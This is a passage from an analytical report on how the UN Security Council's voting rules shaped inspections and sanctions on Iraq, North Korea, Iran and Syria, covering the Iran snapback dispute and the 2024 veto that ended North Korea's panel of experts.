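Iraq let the inspectors in once the United States was threatening to invade. On 8 November 2002 all 15 members voted for Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach", gave it "a final opportunity" to comply, and warned of "serious consequences" if it failed.

The permanent members could agree on this text because it left open who would decide that Iraq had failed to comply. It required the inspectors to report any obstruction, after which the Council would meet "to consider the situation". France, Russia and China said that this ruled out any automatic use of force. The American ambassador told the Council that the resolution had no hidden triggers, but that it also did not stop any state from acting to defend itself or to enforce earlier resolutions.

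In less than four months UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and had destroyed about 70 of the missiles by mid-March. It found no stockpiles. In January 2003 Blix told the Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In March he reported that cooperation had improved and that the remaining work would take months. Mohamed ElBaradei reported that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that documents purporting to show Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic.

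The United States, the United Kingdom and Spain wanted a further resolution, with a deadline of 17 March. France announced that it would vote no, but even without a veto the sponsors lacked the nine votes they needed. Bulgaria was the only other member that openly supported them. The sponsors withdrew the draft, and the invasion began on 20 March. To justify it legally, the United States and the United Kingdom argued that Iraq's breaches had brought the resolutions of 1990 and 1991 back into effect.

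After the invasion, an American-led search team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The inspectors had been mostly right. In the early 1990s, their findings determined what Iraq had to destroy. In 2003, they made it easier for undecided Council members such as Chile and Mexico to withhold their votes, so the invasion went ahead without the Council's authority. But the findings did not end the sanctions, because the United States could veto lifting them despite the IAEA's favourable reports, and they did not prevent the war.

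### North Korea: from concern to sanctions

North Korea had not recently been at war, and it bordered China. In March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council on 1 April. A week later the Council's president issued a statement of concern. In May, with China abstaining, the Council passed Resolution 825, which "called upon" North Korea to reconsider.

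Mutalov explains that governments generally take "decides" and "demands" in a Council resolution to create legal obligations, but not "urges" or "calls upon". Resolution 825 therefore created no obligations. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect and began to negotiate with the United States. The resulting 1994 Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years in exchange for help with civilian reactors.

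The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea cancelled the "suspension" of its withdrawal from the treaty and declared itself out at once, arguing that 89 days of the notice period had already run in 1993. Most lawyers rejected this argument. The Council again expressed concern but imposed nothing, partly to leave room for diplomacy. China later hosted six-country talks that included the United States and Russia.

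After North Korea tested several ballistic missiles in July 2006, the Council demanded that it stop, but Russia and China insisted on leaving Chapter VII out of the resolution. According to Mutalov, they feared that the United States would treat a Chapter VII text as permission to enforce it alone, by economic or military means. The fear was reasonable, because the United States had used old Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq in 2003.

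The first nuclear test, in October 2006, changed their position. Over the next eleven years China and Russia voted for every new round of sanctions. The main ones were these:

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Arms embargo; ban on luxury goods; sanctions committee |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second nuclear test | Cargo inspections; limits on financial services; panel of experts |
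| 2094 (March 2013) | Third nuclear test | Tighter financial restrictions |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | Cap on coal exports; ban on exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Long-range missile tests | Full ban on exports of coal, iron and iron ore; no increase in workers abroad |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Long-range missile test | Imports of refined oil capped at 500,000 barrels a year; all workers abroad to go home by the end of 2019 |

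These measures cost North Korea and its neighbours a lot. North Korea had earned $1.2 billion from coal in 2016, about 40 per cent of its export revenue. Mutalov attributes the Council's agreement in 2016 and 2017 to alarm over the nuclear and missile tests, and to pressure from the first Trump administration, which wanted sanctions it could later trade for disarmament.

China and Russia also set limits on what they would accept. Resolution 1718 invoked the Charter article covering measures short of force, which made it harder to read the resolution as a licence to attack. In September 2017 the United States proposed a complete oil embargo but settled for caps on supply. China, which supplies most of North Korea's oil, was unwilling to risk the collapse of a state on its border.

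### Sanctions without the neighbours

The Security Council relies on member states to carry out the sanctions it votes for. China and Russia are two of the three countries that border North Korea, and Mutalov judges that neither seriously tried to send all the North Korean workers home. A 2019 report that Mutalov cites put North Korea's oil imports at seven times the sanctions limit, with China and Russia as the main suppliers. In June 2019, the United States asked the sanctions committee to declare that the limit had been broken, but China and Russia blocked the request.

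At this stage the two governments were still trying to loosen the sanctions from within. In 2021 they revived a proposal to lift some minor ones, such as the bans on seafood and statue exports. Mutalov sees no intention before 2022 to dismantle the whole regime.

In 2022, North Korea fired about 90 missiles, including intercontinental ones. Under Resolution 2397, which all 15 Council members had supported, the Council "will take action" to cut North Korea's oil supply further if it launches an intercontinental missile. In May, the United States proposed a resolution to do this. Thirteen members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it, the first vetoes cast over North Korea.

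The promise in Resolution 2397 failed because it depended on a new vote. If the resolution had lowered the oil cap automatically after a launch, Russia and China would have needed nine votes and the consent of the United States to stop the cut.

Russia had invaded Ukraine three months before the veto and soon needed ammunition. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, found that sanctioned Russian ships had carried 8 to 11 million rounds out of North Korea since mid-2023, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The UN arms embargo bans North Korea from exporting weapons, so by importing them Russia had moved from tolerating violations to taking part in them. The two countries signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024, and by December 2025 North Korea had sent 21,000 soldiers to Russia, according to a South Korean state institute.

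### The end of the panel of experts

The panel of experts was then the only UN body investigating those violations. The UN Secretary-General appointed its eight members, and it published two reports a year. The reports mattered because the Council has no police force of its own. Governments and banks used the cases in them to write their own rules, and many countries tried to avoid appearing in the reports.

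Russia and China had obstructed the panel for years before Russia ended it. Aaron Arnold, the panel's finance expert from 2019 to 2021, writes in RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* that they cut its budget and imposed pointless travel restrictions. They also threatened to block its renewal unless the sanctions committee agreed to changes to its mandate. Each change was fairly small, but together they reduced the panel's independence.

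On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea sanctions panel, with thirteen members voting in favour and China abstaining. Russia had proposed, with China's support, that the sanctions themselves expire unless renewed each year (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). The United States called Russia's conditions "completely unacceptable". Yearly renewal would have abolished the reverse veto, because Russia or China could then have ended all the sanctions with a single no vote.

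Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, defended the veto by arguing that the panel had become biased towards the West, that the sanctions had harmed ordinary North Koreans without achieving their aims, and that other UN sanctions on states were subject to review while these were not. China was milder when the General Assembly debated the veto. Its representative said that sanctions should not be "carved in stone" but hoped that members would still find a way to extend the panel, according to UN News' *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel*.

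The complaint about open-ended sanctions has some merit, because one permanent member had kept sanctions on Iraq in place for its own reasons. The charge of bias is weaker, because the panel adopted its reports by consensus and its members included a Russian and a Chinese expert. France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States gave a simpler explanation, that Russia wanted to stop the panel from reporting on Russian purchases of North Korean weapons. Even if that was Russia's motive, the voting rules did not require it to abstain.

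The panel closed on 30 April 2024. The sanctions remained legally binding, and so did the committee's mandate to oversee them.

### A replacement outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do the panel's work. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They created it without a Council resolution, so Russia could not veto it.

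The team has published three reports, including one in May 2025 on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Another, from October 2025, covers cybercrime, including cryptocurrency theft and North Korean programmers who take remote jobs under false identities.

The latest report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (16 September 2026), estimates that North Korea had between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, and that they earned its government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. China hosts 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia 15,000 to 30,000, so at most a few per cent are elsewhere. Some of those in Russia build military drones at a factory complex in Tatarstan. The team accuses the Russian government of creating a visa scheme to disguise workers as students.

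The ranges are too wide to show a trend. Still, Mutalov quotes American figures from 2017 of nearly 50,000 workers in China and about 30,000 in Russia, earning about $500 million a year. Nearly seven years after the deadline for sending every worker home, the numbers may not have fallen much.

Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that some Council members appear to feel the team lacks the authority of a Council-mandated body. The forecast suggests that supporters could expand the team's membership and explain more about how it operates. The team's eleven members are all American allies or close partners. They use public sources and their own governments' information, and outsiders cannot check the government information. Mutalov expects such groups to struggle for legitimacy because a few like-minded states design them and then ask everyone else to cooperate.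 North Korea calls the team a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

The team has tried to meet some of these objections. It told 35 countries in advance what it had found about them, and printed replies that contained new information. Unlike the UN panel, it can also write what it likes about China and Russia. Arnold recalls that China tried to control anything in the panel's reports that it saw as a threat to its sovereignty. However, governments that trusted the panel because Russian and Chinese experts had agreed to its findings have less reason to trust the team.

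### The position in late 2026

The committee still exists but does little that any member might oppose. In August 2026 it had no chair, because Council members could not agree on how to divide such posts for the year. On 18 September it allowed an American charity to send medical equipment for disabled children, the first exemption for aid it had confirmed in four months (Reddy, *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children*, 2026). On 13 November it amended a single entry on its sanctions list (Mr. Sanctions, *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List*, 2026).

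North Korea's weapons programme has continued to grow. In April the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, estimated that the country had "a few dozen" warheads and was probably building another enrichment plant. A Seoul human rights group says North Korea's banned coal exports have recovered, with a shipping network that runs through China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026).

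It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the loss of the panel. In April 2026, the British diplomat Young told the Council that North Korea had launched about 80 ballistic missiles in the two years since the veto (*Russia’s veto of the Panel of Experts was a calculated move*). But North Korea had tested about 90 missiles of various kinds in 2022 alone, while the panel was still working. Russia and China had begun protecting North Korea well before the panel closed, and that protection probably matters more than the loss of the panel's reports.

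Governments that want more pressure on North Korea now impose sanctions themselves. In late October 2026, the eleven countries and the European Union issued a joint statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers. North Korea replied that sanctions would "never work", as The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports.

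In September Russia's deputy foreign minister, Andrei Rudenko, again called for a revision of the open-ended UN sanctions, according to Vedomosti's *МИД РФ* (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom or France could veto any attempt to lift them, and Russia or China could veto any attempt to tighten them. The 2017 measures therefore remain binding on every UN member, including Russia and China, which host nearly all of the workers they were supposed to send home.

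## Can sanctions be protected from a veto? The case of Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came with a procedure called snapback, which let a single government bring back UN sanctions without Russian or Chinese votes. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in August 2025. Most Security Council members hold that the sanctions came back into force a month later. Russia and China deny this and have since blocked almost every decision the Council needs to take to make the sanctions work.

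### Six resolutions with all five votes

After the IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, the Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme in four years. All five permanent members voted for each of them. The table gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution | Vote | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1696 (July 2006) | 14–1–0 | Demand that Iran suspend enrichment by 31 August |
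| 1737 (December 2006) | 15–0–0 | Ban on supplying enrichment, heavy-water and missile technology; asset freezes; sanctions committee |
| 1747 (March 2007) | 15–0–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes |
| 1803 (March 2008) | 14–0–1 | Travel bans; cargo inspections |
| 1835 (September 2008) | 15–0–0 | Earlier demands repeated, no new sanctions |
| 1929 (June 2010) | 12–2–1 | Embargo on heavy weapons; ban on work on nuclear-capable missiles; panel of experts |

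The votes against the six Security Council resolutions on Iran came from Qatar in 2006 and from Brazil and Turkey in 2010, all elected members without a veto. Russia and China negotiated limits on the sanctions instead of vetoing them. Resolution 1737 exempted equipment for light-water reactors, which protected Russia's contract to build a power station at Bushehr. None of the six resolutions banned Iranian oil exports, of which China was a large buyer. Iran kept enriching uranium throughout. The heaviest economic pressure came from American and European sanctions on its oil and banks, which did not need a Council vote.

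By the time serious negotiations began, the Council's voting rules were an obstacle to a deal. The UN sanctions had no end date, so Iran had to worry that the United States would block their removal whatever Iran did. Western governments had to worry that if the Council lifted the sanctions and Iran then cheated, Russia or China could veto restoring them.

### How snapback works

Iran, the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted wider inspections and limits on its nuclear work, including a 3.67 per cent cap on enrichment, and the others promised relief from sanctions in return. Six days later the Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 (UN, 2015). The earlier sanctions resolutions ended in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps.

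Paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231 explain how to bring them back:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another participant. One state is enough, and it does not have to wait for a finding by the IAEA.
2. A 30-day clock starts. Any Council member can propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
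3. The Council votes on that resolution, which needs nine votes and no permanent member against.
4. If the Council has not adopted it after 30 days, the old sanctions resolutions apply again.

Normally, governments that want sanctions need a resolution, which Russia or China can veto. The third step of snapback instead requires a resolution to keep sanctions off, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States can veto. Even if the other 14 members wanted to continue the relief, a single American vote against would end it. This extends the reverse veto, which had kept sanctions on Iraq in place, to sanctions that the Council had already lifted.

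In return, Russia and China got a provision that the returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed with Iran. Under paragraph 8, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints, all provisions of the resolution would end ten years after the deal's "Adoption Day", 18 October 2015. The Council would then take the Iranian nuclear file off its agenda, as the UN noted in its review of the Council's work that year.

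Snapback also restored either all of the old sanctions or none of them, and Iran stated in the deal that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying. A government that wanted to keep the deal could therefore hardly use snapback against a small violation.

### The American attempt of 2020

In May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA still reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later.

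The UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire in October 2020 under the deal. In August the United States asked the Council to extend it, and only the Dominican Republic voted with the Americans. Russia and China voted against, and the other 11 members abstained. Six days later Mike Pompeo, the US Secretary of State, notified the Council of Iranian non-performance to start snapback.

Resolution 2231 lists the United States among the participants in the deal, and Pompeo argued that nothing had removed it from the list. Thirteen of the 15 Council members, including France and the United Kingdom, rejected this. They held that a state could not leave a deal and keep its rights under it. Washington had strengthened their case in 2018 by announcing that it was "ceasing" its participation. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, cited a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice that a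 party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the related rights.

Indonesia and then Niger, which held the Council's presidency in those weeks, declined to take the matter further, so the Council never voted. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he could not act while the position was uncertain. In September the United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government applied them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

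Under its written rules, snapback requires no one's cooperation after the notification. But in 2020 even the United States, the Security Council's most powerful member, could not trigger it alone, because other governments, the Council's president and UN officials had to accept the notification as valid.

### The European notification of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never left the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was in significant non-performance of its commitments. This left just enough time for snapback to take effect before the mechanism expired with the rest of the resolution on 18 October. Russia was also due to take over the Council's presidency at the start of October.

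The three governments had offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. The British ambassador told the Council on 19 September that Iran had not taken these steps, according to the UN record of the meeting. Ten days earlier, Iran had signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria thought this justified giving diplomacy more time.

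South Korea, which held the presidency, put the required draft to a vote that day. Four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. Snapback still made the difference, because without it the nine governments would have needed a new resolution to impose the same sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed it.

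Russia and China tried once more on 26 September, with a draft that would have extended the deal and Resolution 2231 for six months. It also failed, by 4 votes to 9, the UN reported. The old resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September. They were stricter than the deal because they required Iran to suspend enrichment altogether.

### Did Resolution 2231 end on 18 October 2025?

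Russia and China have given their reasons many times, most fully at a Council meeting on 9 June 2026. According to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), an automatic transcript of that meeting, the Russian delegate argued that the European letter was not a notification in the sense of Resolution 2231. He said that the three governments had lost the right to use the deal by breaking it, and that they had failed to take their complaint through its dispute procedure in Vienna before going to the Council. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, explains that this procedure allows 35 days, and that snapback may follow only if it fails.

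If the notification was invalid, the vote of 19 September had no legal effect and the sanctions were not restored. In that case, Resolution 2231 expired as planned on 18 October 2025, and the Council has no Iranian nuclear file to discuss. Russia adds that the sanctions committee ceased to exist in 2015 and that the Council has never decided to revive it.

The European governments reply that the resolution requires only a notification from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance. They had started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, after Iran's first violations, but it never produced a settlement. At a later meeting in 2026, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation*, the British delegate cited more than 60 IAEA reports on Iran's nuclear escalation.

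Both sides cite the expiry date of 18 October, but whether the file closed that day depends on whether the European notification was valid. Under paragraph 9 of the resolution, the expiry does not take place if snapback has already restored the old sanctions.

The Europeans have the better case on the wording. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure, and the test is whether the notifying state itself believes there has been a significant violation. The objection to their conduct is harder to dismiss. In October 2023 they kept sanctions in place that the deal required them to lift, citing Iran's violations, and in 2020 they had argued that a state could lose the right to use snapback through its own behaviour. But the United States had left the deal, whereas the Europeans had stayed in and were responding to violations that the IAEA had documented.

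No court can impose an answer, so in practice the outcome depended on whom others believed. This time the UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored and put the committee's website and sanctions list back online. Russia called this a breach of Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. The IAEA also began reporting on Iran's obligations under the old resolutions. Neither the Secretariat nor the IAEA had taken these steps in 2020, when Pompeo tried to restore the sanctions.

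### A committee that cannot act

Snapback restored the old resolutions, but those resolutions need people to run them. Nearly all the decisions involved fall under the Council's ordinary rules.

| Task | What it needs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss Iran in the Council | Nine votes, no veto | Meetings took place over Russian and Chinese objections |
| Choose a committee chair | Agreement of all 15 members | No agreement for 2026 |
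| Approve the committee's quarterly report | Consensus | Russia and China blocked it in March and June 2026 |
| Update the sanctions list | Consensus | Russia and China opposed an American request in April 2026 |
| Appoint the panel of experts | No objection from a member | Russia and China rejected the candidates in April 2026 |
| Extend the panel's mandate | Nine votes, no permanent member against | Russia and China vetoed it in September 2026 |

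Supporters of sanctions have won only on the first line. In December 2025 Slovenia, then president of the Council, left the usual meeting on Resolution 2231 off the schedule because members disagreed about it. Several members requested the meeting anyway, and it took place on 23 December. Iran's ambassador, Amir-Saeid Iravani, told the meeting that the Secretary-General had no mandate to report on the resolution and the Council had no mandate to discuss it, according to UN News' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

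Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how the United States, which held the Council presidency in March 2026, tried to restart the committee's reports to the Council, which Resolution 1737 requires every 90 days. The committee had no chair, so the United States drafted a report itself. Russia and China rejected the draft and refused to approve the Council's work programme for the whole month. When the meeting opened on 12 March, Russia demanded a vote on whether to hold it. The agenda passed by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The United States had gone to war with Iran two weeks earlier, and Geo News' *US and allies clash with Russia, China at UN* (2026) reports that the United States used the discussion to justify the war further.

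Much the same happened in June under Colombia's presidency, and the vote was again 11 to 2. France noted that two members had prevented the Council from receiving the report it was meeting to discuss. The American delegate called the report an entirely factual description of the committee's activities. Russia promised never to let the Council adopt restrictions on any state in the committee's name.

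The dispute then spread to sanctions unrelated to Iran. The Council's 15 members normally agree on the chairs of all its committees as a package, but by late summer they had still not done so for 2026. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported that on 19 August the ten elected members and the five countries due to join in January called this "the longest delay in the council's history". The North Korea committee therefore had no chair either, and each month's Council president has had to stand in.

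Each side accuses the other of holding up the Council. Russia complains that European members will not agree to any distribution of chairs unless it includes the Iran committee. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told Massoud that Russia, with implicit Chinese support, was retaliating for snapback and had shown no interest in compromises proposed by elected members. Both accounts can be true, because Russia denies that the Iran committee exists and the Europeans maintain that it does, so either side would concede the point by accepting the other's distribution of chairs.

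Even a working committee would have done little to enforce the arms embargo. Russia and China are the most likely suppliers of the tanks, combat aircraft and warships that Resolution 1929 covers, and neither accepts that the resolution is in force. The embargo therefore mainly binds governments that had little intention of selling Iran such weapons. The restored resolutions are more useful to governments that already want to act against Iran, because they provide a legal basis for freezing assets and inspecting cargo.

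Russia and China have not always protected Iran. On 11 March 2026 they abstained on Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's strikes on Gulf states during the war, and so allowed it to pass. Bahrain had drafted it for its neighbours, and 136 countries sponsored it. Less than a month later, Russia and China vetoed another Bahraini draft, which encouraged states to coordinate the protection of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Resolution 2817 may have been harder to oppose because the complaint came from the Gulf states, with which both powers do business, and because it required nothing of Russia or China.

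### When did the IAEA Board find Iran in non-compliance?

While the Council argued about the old sanctions, the IAEA Board was deciding whether to send it a new case. The Board voted on Iran four times between June 2025 and September 2026.

| Date | What the Board did | Vote | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance; put off the report to the Council | 19–3–11 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso |
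| 20 November 2025 | Demanded information on enriched uranium and bombed sites | 19–3–12 | Russia, China, Niger |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalled the finding; demanded information and access; put off the report again | 21–3–10 | Russia, China, Niger |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Council | 23–3–8 | Russia, China, Niger |

The IAEA Board's own resolutions indicate that it made the finding in June 2025, though published accounts differ on the date. In its resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board "finds" that Iran's failures constitute non-compliance. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), it only "recalls" this finding and regrets that Iran has not remedied its non-compliance over the previous 12 months. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026),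 however, refers to findings in both 2025 and 2026.

The date matters because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, one day after the first resolution. In September 2026, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that Iran had never been non-compliant and that the attacks had caused the supposed violations. A finding made in June 2026 would have been open to that objection, but the 2025 finding concerned much older conduct.

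The Board's finding concerned three places that Iran had never declared: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The IAEA had concluded that they belonged to a secret, organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work there had used undeclared nuclear material. Iran kept unknown material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then moved it elsewhere. Inspectors had been asking since 2019 where uranium particles at these sites came from, and had received no technically credible answer. The Board also found, under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, that the IAEA could not rule out that nuclear material had been diverted.

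Baghaei's objection is stronger against the complaints the Board added later. By June 2026 the Board's main complaint was that Iran had kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium for a year, which began after the bombing. The sponsors answered that the law allowed no exception even after the bombing. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they cited the IAEA's view that no technical or safety reason currently prevented inspectors from reaching the damaged sites.

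### Fifteen months between finding and report

The Board called the report to the Council "required" in the same resolution that postponed it, and promised only to address its "timing and content" later. This fits Goldschmidt's reading of the Statute.

In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors (France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States) called the duty to report "mandatory" and described how the Board had put it off in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, each time to let Iran choose a different path. Iran instead cut back its cooperation. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reported that Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on inspections after the November 2025 vote. In the three months before the September 2026 vote, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility.

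The delay was almost 15 months, compared with a little over four in 2005 and 2006. It probably did the sponsors little harm, because snapback had already brought about anything the report could lead to. In 2006 Russia and China had voted for the report, and new sanctions were a real prospect. In 2026 the old sanctions were back, at least on paper, and the IAEA was already sending its regular findings on Iran to the Security Council under the restored resolutions. The sponsors said their draft had "one narrow purpose", to carry out the Board's duty under the Statute.

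Still, the sponsors' support in Vienna rose from 19 votes to 23 after the first two resolutions, as abstentions fell by four. On the day of the September vote, Russia, China and Iran issued a joint statement calling the report legally baseless and a politicisation of a technical matter.

### The veto on a panel that never started

The day after the Board's vote, supporters of the sanctions pushed in New York for the committee to resume work, but Russia and China refused, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026).

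The panel of experts had a more urgent problem, because its mandate was due to run out on 26 September 2026. Resolution 1929 had created the panel for one year, and the Council had to renew its mandate each summer until the nuclear deal. In June 2015, for example, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2224 (2015)* (2015) extended the mandate to July 2016. Snapback started a new one-year term, but no expert had begun work, because Russia and China had turned down the candidates. The United States proposed extending the mandate for another year.

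On 17 September Russia and China vetoed the draft. Pakistan and Somalia abstained, as they had in the March vote on the agenda. Anadolu reported that the American delegate accused Russia and China of wanting "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities". Russia's delegate repeated that the Council had finished considering the Iranian issue and that the meeting had no legal basis.

China gave a broader explanation when the UN General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October. According to Global Issues, its representative, Sun Lei, blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal, the "maximum pressure" campaign that followed, and two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations. These political objections to the sanctions would apply even if the European notification were valid, and they are the ones most likely to persuade governments that have no view on the meaning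 of paragraph 11.

After the veto, the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel and focus on finding a chair for the committee and updating the sanctions list. Russia and China must consent to both.

The drafters of Resolution 2231 could have made snapback protect more than it did. They could have provided that a restored panel would continue until the Council voted to close it, or that the Council's president would chair the committee if members could not agree on anyone else. Russia and China would then have needed American, British and French consent to shut down the panel or the committee. But Russia and China would have had to accept those terms in 2015, when all sides hoped that nobody would ever use snapback. The drafters also did not provide a way to handle disputes over whether a notification was valid, although raising such a dispute was the obvious way for a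 defeated permanent member to reject the outcome.

The restored sanctions have also complicated any future settlement. Security Council Report thinks the best solution is an agreement between Iran and the United States, endorsed by the Council, that limits Iran's nuclear programme and lifts the sanctions again. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each veto such a resolution. Voting for it would also be awkward for Russia and China, because they say the sanctions do not exist.

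The Council took up the Board's report on 27 October 2026. Russia denied that the meeting was legal, and China criticised American policy on Iran. On 7 December the Council met again to hear the Secretary-General's latest report on how states were carrying out Resolution 2231 (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). The report covered June to December 2026, although Russia and China held that the resolution had ended more than seven months before that period began.

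## What happens when the suspect is a great power or its ally?

Russia supported Iran diplomatically at the Security Council, and it supported Syria both diplomatically and militarily. From September 2015, Russian aircraft fought alongside the Syrian government, which international inspectors were investigating for chemical attacks. Russia used its vetoes to end that investigation in 2017. Other governments then moved the work to the OPCW, where no state has a veto, and later suspended Syria's voting rights there.

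### The agreement of 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The American government estimated the death toll at more than 1,400. President Barack Obama had called chemical attacks a "red line" a year earlier, and the United States prepared air strikes. But the British parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress to authorize the strikes, a vote he was likely to lose.

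Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. On 14 September Sergei Lavrov and John Kerry, the Russian and American foreign ministers, agreed in Geneva on a plan to remove and destroy them by mid-2014. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) attributes Syria's decision to pressure from both powers and the threat of air strikes.

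On 27 September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a timetable for destroying Syria's chemical weapons, and the Security Council unanimously endorsed it in Resolution 2118. If Syria failed to comply, or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons, the Security Council would "impose measures under Chapter VII". The resolution did not specify any measures, so a penalty would need a new resolution, which Russia could veto. Four years later the Security Council made a similar promise about North Korea's oil, which also depended on a new resolution that Russia could veto.

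The removal itself went well. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships carried them out of the port of Latakia, with Russian and Chinese warships among the escorts. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States dealt with the rest. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. The OPCW has since confirmed the destruction of all the declared chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

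The United States wanted to avoid a war and Russia wanted to spare an ally from air strikes, so for about a year both pressed Syria to give up its chemical weapons. But the inspectors were working from Syria's own list of what it had.

### Six vetoes

Syrian helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine on rebel-held villages in the spring of 2014, while the declared chemicals were still leaving the country. States do not have to declare chlorine, which has many civilian uses, but the Convention bans using it as a weapon. The OPCW sent a Fact-Finding Mission, which had a mandate to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not to identify who had used them.

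In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favor, filled this gap by creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. Its mandate lasted one year and needed a new resolution to continue. In 2016 the team attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces and one mustard gas attack to the Islamic State group.

The Security Council had promised measures for this situation in Resolution 2118. France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed sanctions in February 2017, and Russia and China vetoed them. On 4 April sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The table lists the six drafts on chemical weapons in Syria that Russia vetoed between February 2017 and April 2018, with the votes for, votes against and abstentions on each.

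| Date | What the draft would have done | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Imposed sanctions over the attacks already attributed to Syria | 9–3–3 |
| 12 April 2017 | Condemned the Khan Shaykhun attack and demanded Syrian flight records | 10–2–3 |
| 24 October 2017 | Extended the joint investigation for a year | 11–2–2 |
| 16 November 2017 | Extended it for a year, in an American draft | 11–2–2 |
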